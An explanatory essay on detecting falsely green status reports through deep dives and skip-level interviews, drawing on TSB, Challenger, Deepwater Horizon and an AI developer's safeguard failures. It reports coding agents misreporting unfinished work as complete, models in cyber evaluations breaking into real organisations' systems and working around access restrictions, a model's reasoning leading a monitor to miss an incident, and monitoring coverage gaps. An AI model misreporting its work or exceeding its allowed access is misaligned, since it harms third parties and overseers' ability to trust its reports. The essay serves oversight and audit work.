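# Detecting Watermelon Reporting Through Independent Validation and Triangulation

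## What watermelon reporting is and who checks reported status

Watermelon reporting means reporting a status as green when the underlying state is amber or red, whether knowingly or not. The name comes from the fruit, which is green outside and red inside, and from the project management practice of rating a project's health as red, amber (or yellow) or green. *Watermelon Projects*, an article on the website of the Project Management Institute, a professional body, links the problem to organisational growth. Leaders of a large organisation cannot follow every project, so they ask for summaries, and reducing a complex effort to one colour can bring "a shocking loss of fidelity". Academic researchers study the same behaviour under plainer names. *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Thompson and Smith, 2009), for example, examines how project managers report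 selectively to their executives.

Organisations define status colours differently. The UK government rates its largest projects by how likely they are to succeed. According to Civil Service World's *Government Major Projects Portfolio*, green means that delivery on time, on budget and to the right quality "appears highly likely", with no major outstanding issue that seriously threatens it. Highways Magazine reported that, at the end of March 2026, 29 of the 189 projects were green, 109 were amber, 34 were red and 17 were exempt from rating.

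In the Australian state of Victoria, projects rate themselves on cost and time against fixed limits. Under the criteria in the Victorian Auditor-General's *Major Projects Performance Reporting 2025* (2026), a project is red on cost if it is likely to run more than 20% over budget, and red on time if it is likely to finish more than six months late. Both are measured against the current approved budget and schedule, so a project can go back to green when the government approves more money, even if nothing has changed on site. A project is also red on benefits if it has no system for measuring them and no data on them. Without a rule like that, an unmeasured item can be reported as green indefinitely.

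### How detail disappears on the way up

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer tests a filter that should block questions about biological weapons. The engineer reports to the team that the filter caught 97% of the English test prompts, that nobody has tried other languages, and that one internal platform keeps no log of what passes through it. The manager, condensing nine such notes, writes that the filter is live and did well in English. A director then marks biological misuse green on the board's dashboard. Each of them wrote something defensible, but the board never learns that other languages are untested or that one platform keeps no log.

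A single colour also doesn't show whether a project is improving or getting worse. *RAG Status*, a post from the UK's Association for Project Management, observes that amber looks a lot more positive if the project was red for the previous two months. Amber after a year of green would be a warning.

At an AI developer, the first report in the chain may come from a model. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes a large majority of the code that the company merges into its production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out software tasks with little supervision, also report on their own work, sometimes inaccurately. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified such inaccurate claims and found that 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated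 what the work had achieved. The largest group of these overstatements, 110 claims, presented unfinished work as complete. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed the branch to the main repository, while the pull request (the proposed change that reviewers would look at) tracked a different branch in a contributor's own copy, so the changes never reached the pull request. A manager who relays that "Done" in good faith passes on the agent's error.

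Microsoft's *There's No Room For Watermelons*, an engineer's post, says people commonly report the status they think managers want to see. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, a scholarly study, describes the wider pattern as a self-reinforcing cycle of distrust.

### Three kinds of wrong green

A false report marks work green when the work is in worse shape and the report's author knows or suspects it. For example, a team lead at an AI developer learns on Thursday that a monitoring tool has been dropping a tenth of its alerts, but marks monitoring green on Friday because a fix is due next week.

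When a measure is faulty, the author reports sincerely, but the metric does not track what people use it to track. Suppose a team finds that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a standard test. Nobody has noticed that the test questions leaked into the training data, so the model has learned to refuse those questions and may well answer other dangerous ones.

A green status has a gap in scope when it is true of what the author examined but readers take it to cover more. For example, a security team inspects every server in the company's own data centres, finds them sound, and reports that the model weights (the files that make up a trained model) are secure, but the team never checked the copies held by a cloud provider.

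Anthropic has documented a gap in scope. The company uses classifiers, automated filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a "very low" rating for the relevant risk. In August it corrected the rating to "low", explaining that the earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". By that account, the published rating could be wrong without anyone lying or any metric malfunctioning.

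A case can change kind as people learn more. Once an author notices a gap in scope and leaves the status green, the report is false. Different kinds also call for different checks. Pressing the author harder may expose a false report, but it won't reveal a faulty measure, because the author believes the number and will repeat it with confidence.

### What status means inside a frontier AI developer

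Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually report safety status in words and scores. The equivalent of a green status may be a risk rating of "very low", a capability threshold that no model has reached, a safeguard that is running, or a reassuring test result. Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published more about its own failures and reviews than most developers have.

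One form of status brings the others together. A risk report is a developer's periodic written assessment of the severe risks its models pose and of its safeguards. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the current version of its safety policy, the company assessed all its models, including those it runs only internally, and said it expected to publish a new edition every three to six months. For each of four categories of catastrophic risk it described how the harm could come about, which models mattered, what they could do and which safeguards were in place, and then gave an overall rating. The summary table contained these entries, here shortened:

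| Risk | Main safeguards | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with high-stakes access | Internal monitoring, security controls, alignment audits | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Monitoring of research capabilities, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Classifiers, vetting of exempt users, searches for ways round the filters, controls against theft of weights | Very low but not negligible |
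| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Monitoring of capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The document loses detail as it summarizes. Anthropic supports the sabotage rating with about 45 pages that argue four claims about its model, work through eight pathways to harm and set out limitations of its own safeguards. The table reduces all this to five words. Directly below the table, Anthropic condenses further, stating that risks are low for each of its priority threat models and dropping the "substantial uncertainty" about novel weapons. A director who reads only this closing statement will get a different picture from one who reads the whole document, though neither will have read anything false.

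The words in the table also have no numeric limits like the Victorian ones, which leaves room for argument. In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web noted that Anthropic also said its arguments likely still supported "very low" and that it had moved the rating to reflect uncertainty. Senior people had argued on both sides. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases the rating on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and then lists four ways in which the analysis could be mistaken, including that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

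A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which a developer has promised in advance to respond in some way. As restated by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall capabilities to be advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Thresholds can change between editions, and Anthropic reworded two of them between February and August 2026.

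Risk can be rated low even when a warning threshold may have been crossed, and a board that sees only the rating would have no reason to ask about the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August analysis of automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

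Safeguard coverage is the share of models, users and traffic that a protection reaches. Readers can easily mistake a list of safeguards for coverage. The February table listed classifiers as a protection, but they did not cover the contractor platforms.

Two tests of the same model can give quite different impressions, so it matters which result reaches the board. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives scores for Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on the company's general capability index. On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's clearest evaluations are also saturated, meaning that models already score so high that further gains in ability no longer show. A flat score on one of these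 tests therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to improve.

### Who checks, and what they can demand

The board of directors has the broadest right to information inside a company. Managers answer to it, so it can normally call for any document, question any executive and commission an outside review. In practice, it relies mostly on papers that those managers prepare, and it has to know what to ask for. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust also elects directors to the board and can request an external review of a risk report. It had not requested one when the August risk report came out.

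Internal audit checks an organisation's controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. Auditors normally have standing access to records, systems and staff, so they don't have to negotiate each request. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave an internal Stress-Testing Team all the text it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate, a task that overlaps with internal audit. Such a team amounts to internal audit only if it answers to the board, because if it answers to the executives whose ratings it reviews, they can overrule it before the board hears anything.

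Regulators and independent evaluators can check reported status from outside the company. A regulator can demand only what the law entitles it to, though it can usually punish a refusal. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. An individual legislator has far less leverage. US Representative Greg Casar sent Anthropic a letter asking which period, models and kinds of test its review of 141,006 evaluation runs had covered, and whether the three security incidents it had found were the only ones. Answers to these questions would expose a gap in the review's scope, but according to the letter, the company had failed to answer them fully.

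An outside evaluator has no legal powers and sees only what the developer agrees to show, so access varies widely. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the document, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, a right it did not use.

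These checkers have five main techniques for testing a reported green. In a deep dive, they trace one reported claim down to the raw evidence. In a skip-level interview, an overseer talks with staff at least one level below the manager who reports the status. Checkers can also compare leading indicators, which show whether safeguards are working before any harm occurs, with lagging indicators, which record failures, near misses and harm that have already happened. They can check metric definitions over time to see whether this quarter's green means the same thing as last quarter's. In independent recomputation, they reproduce a reported figure without relying on the people who reported it. Combining techniques is triangulation if the sources behind them go wrong for different reasons, because a disagreement between them then exposes a mistake.

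## Deep dives that follow one green claim down to the raw evidence

In a deep dive, the examiner picks one green claim, such as "our biological-weapon filter is live", and keeps asking what evidence supports it until they have personally read the underlying log, test result or configuration file.

Most other checks stop before reaching the raw evidence. In a management presentation, the people who did the work choose the evidence, and directors can't easily ask about a platform the slides leave out. A routine compliance audit starts from a fixed list of requirements, so managers have less say over what it covers. But the auditor usually has many controls to check and may accept a written policy or a screenshot as proof that a control exists, without finding out whether it runs on every system. A signed assurance adds no new evidence. It records who vouched for a claim, which helps settle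 responsibility afterwards and may make the signatory more careful, but someone who relied on a colleague's word can still sign in good faith and be wrong.

### How to carry one out

In the earlier example, an engineer tested the filter only in English, and a director then marked it green. An examiner could check that green rating in six steps.

1. Restate the green as a claim that could be false. It is hard to say what would contradict "biological misuse: green". A single unchecked message would contradict "since 1 March the filter has checked every message to our models, on every platform and in every language". If the manager objects to one of the "everys", the examiner has already learned where to look.
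2. List everything the claim should cover, working from records that the filter team doesn't keep, such as billing data, account lists and supplier contracts. The team's own list will contain the platforms where the team installed the filter.
3. Walk through the control with an engineer who runs it, following one message from the user's keyboard to the model's answer. At each stage, ask which settings could switch the filter off, who can change them and who would notice.
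4. Send a test case through, from an ordinary account on each platform on the list. The test can be a harmless message that the filter should block. Check that the block happened, and also that a record of it reached the person who is supposed to review such records.
5. Read a sample of raw records, including conversations that the filter let pass. An examiner who reads only what the filter caught will never see what it missed.
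6. Look for paths that bypass the control: exempt accounts, test environments, contractors' tools, old versions of the software. One useful check is to compare the number of messages the models answered with the number the filter scored. Any difference is traffic that went round the filter.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal model use shows why the second step matters. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity side of that report, the monitors read all outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools, and a quarter of the potentially impactful actions that common coding agents take. They read 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use and about 0.02% of everything else. A manager could truthfully report that monitoring is live on all of this traffic. But according to the commentary, the cybersecurity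 incidents behind August's higher misalignment rating all happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage.

After a deep dive, the examiner can often give the board a narrower green claim instead of a pass or a fail. If the claim becomes "working for English on the public platforms, unknown elsewhere", for example, the directors then know what to ask for next.

### TSB's 2018 migration

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that was not ready for them. TSB had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still rented its IT from Lloyds. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British banking regulator, TSB wanted to leave that arrangement because it expected to save money and have more freedom to change its systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which bid to take over TSB in March 2015, planned to move TSB to a version of Sabadell's own platform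 by the end of 2017. Sabadell's IT company, Sabis, led the work.

After the launch, as many as 1.9 million people could not use TSB's online banking, and for some of them the problem lasted weeks. The failure cost the bank £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses (Lunn, 2019, *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*). Regulators later fined the bank £48 million. TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, and Credit Strategy quoted the firm's central finding: "TSB went live with a system that was neither stable nor complete." The firm also concluded that Sabis was not ready to operate the platform.

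Before the launch, the board had heard that TSB was ready to go live. That was the judgement of the bank's head of IT, who had not alerted management to problems with the system, according to Williams (2019). Slaughter and May called the assessment "ill-judged". It rested on confirmations from Sabis that it was ready to operate the platform. The Prudential Regulation Authority took action against the chief information officer personally for relying on those confirmations and not continuing to assess whether Sabis was capable of operating the platform, according to the law firm Freshfields. Sabis's own suppliers had signed contracts that met the regulator's outsourcing rules, but the regulator didn't accept this as a substitute for checking.

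So the claim of readiness had passed through several layers before it reached the directors. Sabis depended on 85 suppliers and had no experience of managing so many British subcontractors, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's account of the regulators' findings. TSB had carried out no due diligence on whether Sabis could deliver the migration, perhaps partly because the two companies had the same owner. According to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*, TSB did not assess Sabis as it would have an outside supplier.

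Suppose a director had examined one claim before the launch, that the platform could carry all five million customers, and had asked for the load-test results from each data centre. The testers had used only one of the two new data centres. FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review* reports that Sabis had recommended this to avoid interrupting cash machine services. Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, as saying that if the review was right, Sabis had "rolled the dice" and kept the decision from him and the rest of the board. The director's request would have revealed the decision, because only one set of results existed.

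The director might then have asked what the testers had been unable to test. Tech Monitor reported that TSB and Sabis had no separate environment for performance tests, so they ran them on a system already supporting live services. Protecting those services limited the kinds of test they could run. The director could also have asked who was responsible for each test, since Mishcon de Reya noted that testing responsibilities had changed without the board or its committees knowing. Finally, the director could have asked to see the conditions for going live and the evidence that the bank had met each one. IBM, which TSB brought in to help fix the problem, found no sign that anyone had applied rigorous conditions, according to Computer Weekly.

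Slaughter and May acknowledged that the directors had asked pertinent questions, but found that they had left out some "common sense challenges". The directors also took no independent advice on the project as a whole, so they had nobody of their own to judge the answers. TSB's chairman, Richard Meddings, said the review did not give the full picture. Some of the criticism does benefit from hindsight, because investigators who know which part broke can easily name the question that would have exposed it, while the board had a great many claims to consider. The untested data centre is harder to excuse on those grounds, because anyone who listed what the readiness claim covered would have written down two data centres and looked for a test result for each.

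### The classifiers that did not run

Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months because of a single setting. The Next Web reported that traffic from the platforms carried a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use, and that the flag switched off the blocking. It also switched off the logging, so exchanges the classifiers would have caught left no record to review.

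Other protections on these platforms were weak. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that would have stopped an attacker. The vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate fixed sets of answers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer hired to attack a model's safeguards.

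A dashboard built on the classifiers' logs would have stayed green throughout. Suppose that the public platforms handle 10 million exchanges a week, that the classifiers flag 500 of them, and that staff review all 500. The dashboard shows that staff have reviewed 100% of flagged exchanges. The contractors' 133 million exchanges over eleven months add nearly 3 million a week. Because the classifiers and logging are off for this traffic, it adds no flags or reviews, and the dashboard still shows 100%. A separate row for the contractor platforms would show zero flags, which looks even better. To find the gap, someone has to compare the logs with a separate count of the exchanges the models answered. In this example, the models answered about 13 million exchanges in a week and the classifiers scored 10 million.

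A deep dive at any time in those eleven months could have found the problem in several ways. An examiner who listed the model's users from supplier contracts would have found the vendors. If the examiner had used a contractor's account to send a harmless test message of a kind the classifiers should have blocked, the message would have gone through and left no trace in the logs. An engineer explaining the control might also have mentioned the internal-use flag, and the examiner could then have asked which traffic carried it.

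Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains how Anthropic found the gap. In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a different failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

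For the classifier gap, the company had to work out what had happened during eleven months in which the classifiers had recorded nothing. It still had the conversations. Anthropic ran one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that people had sent in the period and told it to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and these broke down as follows:

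| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. This is fairly good evidence about the 62 conversations and weaker evidence about the 133 million exchanges. The 30 random transcripts all came from the red-teaming group, so they help show whether Anthropic sorted that group correctly, but they provide no evidence about dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. To estimate how many it missed, staff would also have had to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts,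 and The Next Web doesn't report that they did.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the reasoning is that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained interaction. The company nevertheless corrected its February rating upwards and wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference seems right, because the safeguard had failed to cover a large part of what it was meant to cover for almost a year without setting off any alarm. The absence of alarms about the company's other safeguards therefore deserves less trust as well.

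### The search for test runs that reached the internet

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had escaped tests that should have been sealed.

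Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reading transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It searched 141,006 runs and by 24 July had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

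In each test, Claude was told to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was also told that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

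An engineer could easily have tested the claim "This environment has no internet access" by trying to load a public web page from inside each environment before the first run. Anthropic listed careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, along with live monitoring and a more thorough reading of transcripts or network logs. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from these environments, who was responsible for reviewing them, and whether anyone had noticed odd outbound traffic before 23 July. The office complained that Anthropic had already left the question about odd traffic unanswered once. A reviewer doing a deep dive would ask the engineers the same questions and ask to see the logs.

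The July search also had a gap in scope. It covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the company had not identified all of them. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, it found a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, as Anthropic reported in September. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic first scanned these for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

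The words "as severe" limit the September result. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described lesser cases. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged these cases significantly less severe, so they don't contradict the September result, but it would be wrong to remember that result as "no other incidents."

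Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that the models believed they were in a simulation. The evidence for this was largely what the models had written in their reasoning. By September the company had rerun the models from points within the transcripts, changing the evidence in front of them. Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, did not meaningfully change its behaviour when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on Claude's own statements.

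In a deep dive at an AI developer, a transcript is raw evidence of what a model did, because it records the commands the model ran. But the reasoning between the commands is the model's own account of itself, so an examiner should treat it as one more report to test.

Since the incidents, Anthropic has made parts of the procedure routine. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now requires testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every cybersecurity evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations, it found several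 more misconfigurations that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

### Which claims deserve the effort

Deep dives are best at finding gaps in scope, because the examiner looks for what the reported claim leaves out. They can also expose a false report if the raw records contradict it and the report's author has not chosen which records the examiner sees. They are less good at detecting a faulty measure. In the earlier example of leaked test questions, an examiner could trace the 99% refusal rate to the transcripts, find that every refusal was genuine, and trust the rate more, even though the leak had made it meaningless.

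A deep dive mainly takes the time of experts who understand the control well enough to follow it, and they are often the people who built it or are busy building the next one. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially provides for eight weeks to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents, which involved seven runs in all. AI models have greatly reduced the work of reading, and no team of people could have gone through 9.2 million transcripts, but the models can miss problems. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. People therefore still need to read some of what the models have cleared.

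Even a large effort will fail if it examines the wrong claim. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide drive to harden its defences, and the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. By Anthropic's own account, the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Similarly, a careful study of how well the biological classifiers resist trickery would have missed the contractor platforms, which had no classifier to trick.

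Developers have often learned where to look because something went wrong. Anthropic searched its test runs because of OpenAI's disclosure, and heard about the stolen API key from an outsider. While investigating worrying behaviour in a recent model, its staff discovered that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had not worked for several generations of models, as Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted from the August risk report. In another case in the same report, people noticed unmonitored agents running on a cluster with very sensitive resources only after one of them had deleted many other jobs.

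To find such gaps before they cause trouble, a board has to pick claims that still look healthy. The cases here suggest starting where a control depends on another organisation. TSB relied on Sabis, the contractors worked for outside vendors, and Irregular built the environments that were supposed to be offline. In each case, people on one side assumed something that nobody had verified on the other. Claims that rest on a single setting and counts that have always been zero are also good candidates. It also makes sense to choose a few claims at random, so that teams can't predict which ones they will have to defend.

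Outsiders can't tell whether other developers have gaps like Anthropic's. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which could mean that they have fewer failures, haven't looked, or have kept quiet. A regulator with the power to request documents could start small by asking how many exchanges the models answered last month on each platform, including those that only staff and contractors use, and how many the classifiers scored.

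## Skip-level interviews with the people below the reporting manager

A deep dive can take weeks to uncover something that the engineers already know. In the earlier example, the engineer who tested the biological filter knew that nobody had tried it outside English, and a director could have learned this in a ten-minute conversation. A skip-level interview is a conversation like this between an overseer and someone below the manager who reports the status. The overseer starts it, chooses whom to talk to and can follow up on odd answers.

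Senior people also hear from staff in other ways. A whistleblower decides when to speak and what about, so the board learns only what someone was willing to risk reporting. A staff survey reaches more people, but nobody can ask respondents what they meant, and the company usually writes the questions and summarises the results. On a site tour, the hosts choose the route, and staff talk to the visitors with their managers nearby.

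### How to run the interviews

An auditor testing the claim that a company monitors all its internal AI agents should pick interviewees from a payroll list, because a manager who nominates them will tend to choose people who are pleased with the project. The interviewees should include people who depend on the monitor as well as those who built it. Someone who recently left the team is often worth interviewing too. Eight interviews in a team of 40 can show that people disagree, but not how many hold each view.

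The interviewer then asks each person separately, in the same words, "Of the agent sessions that ran last week, what percentage did the monitor read?" The question asks for a percentage because two people can both call coverage "good" when one means 95% and the other means 40%. Someone who can't give a single figure can give a range, and "I don't know" is worth recording. Separate interviews keep the most senior person from setting the figure for everyone else.

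The best follow-up question is "How do you know?" One engineer may have counted sessions in the logs on Monday. Another may have seen the manager's dashboard or read a coding agent's summary. Only the engineer who counted isn't relying on someone else's report.

The auditor then groups the answers by level. Suppose the director says 100%, the manager says 95%, three engineers say between 55% and 60%, and two more don't know. The engineers could be wrong, perhaps because the manager knows about a second monitor that they have never worked on. But the auditor now knows exactly where to start a deep dive. If the engineers had all said 95% and cited the manager's dashboard, their agreement would have added almost no evidence.

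People will only be candid if they trust the auditor to protect them. Before each interview, the auditor should explain who will see the notes. The report should group answers by level, leave out names and identifying details, and cover enough people that the manager can't work out who said what. But if only one engineer can read the logs, the manager will know who supplied any figure from them, so the auditor should request the logs openly and cite them instead. The law protects some employees who speak up, but an auditor shouldn't promise more protection than the organisation can deliver.

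### Feynman's questions at NASA

The physicist Richard Feynman used much of this approach as a member of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the January 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

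Feynman also collected estimates of a narrower risk, that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. He interviewed managers and engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for the engines, and talked informally with engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines. The last column of the table below converts each estimate into the average time between failures if NASA launched once a week.

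| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | About 1,900 years |
| Rocketdyne engineers | 1 in 10,000 | About 190 years |
| Marshall engineers | 1 in 300 | About 6 years |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 1 to 2 years |

The engineers disagreed with one another as well as with management, so the result depended heavily on who was interviewed. The gap with management was tenfold for the manufacturer's engineers and more than three hundredfold for the Marshall engineers who reported to management.

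Feynman checked the engineers' figures against the engines' test and flight history, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so one failure in 250,000 seconds meant a rate of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He concluded that nobody could justify a lower estimate for the engines, even without counting the problems NASA knew about and hadn't solved. That rate is close to the Marshall engineers' figure and 200 times management's, and NASA went on to lose two Shuttles in 135 missions.

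Asking for numbers also exposed weak reasoning. In a 1985 safety study, NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement, while uncrewed ones used numerical probabilities. If so, it was hard to explain why the engineers judged the risk to be so much higher than management did.

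Feynman had advantages that a board usually lacks, because he was asking after a disaster and with the backing of a presidential commission. Hindsight may have made the engineers more pessimistic about the Shuttle as a whole, but it is a weaker explanation for their engine estimates, because all three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

### The visit to the Deepwater Horizon

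Executives can spend hours with front-line staff without discussing the main danger. In April 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven workers. Four senior managers from BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, had arrived about seven hours earlier for a "management visibility tour" and were still touring the rig when the well blew out. According to Hopkins's conference paper *Management walks arounds*, there were several signs in those hours that the well was "flowing", meaning that oil and gas were forcing their way up past barriers that should have held them back.

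The visitors' interest in safety centred on accidents to individuals. Hopkins, in *Management walk-arounds*, the journal version, argues that visiting managers too often understand safety as "slips, trips and falls" and overlook the hazards that can blow up a rig. *Process Safety v Personal Safety*, a training article, says more bluntly in its account of the visit that people in the Gulf industry had no concept of major hazard risk at all, so they thought of personal injuries when anyone mentioned safety.

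The visitors could have asked about the well. Drilling crews continuously circulate fluid into and out of a well, and the two flows normally balance. If more comes out than goes in, oil or gas may be entering. *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout* (Hopkins, 2011) examined why the system for spotting this early warning failed, and argued that neither company had been serious about making it work. A visitor could have asked a crew member how much fluid had gone in and come out during the past hour, who was watching the difference at that moment, and what reading would make that person shut the well. The crew might have replied in good faith that nothing was wrong, because the monitoring had failed them too. But a visitor could have checked on the spot whether anyone was watching the flow.

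Managers drift towards the smaller hazards because anyone can notice a wet floor or a missing handrail, while asking about flow requires some idea of how wells behave. Incentives may make this worse. Hopkins notes that some companies write a required number of site visits into senior managers' performance agreements, and a manager can meet such a target without learning anything. A director visiting an AI developer could make the same mistake by asking staff about workload and safety culture, hearing sincere and encouraging answers, and leaving without asking whether the monitors had run on every cluster that week.

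### The survey of 16 staff at Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development "very low", arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had saturated most of the tests of this ability, so the case rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. These details come from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, whose reviewers saw the survey questions.

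The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which respondents would have chosen whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%. So even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers would have been compatible with a risk that was not very low.

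Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly and later explained that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. The company then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct this.

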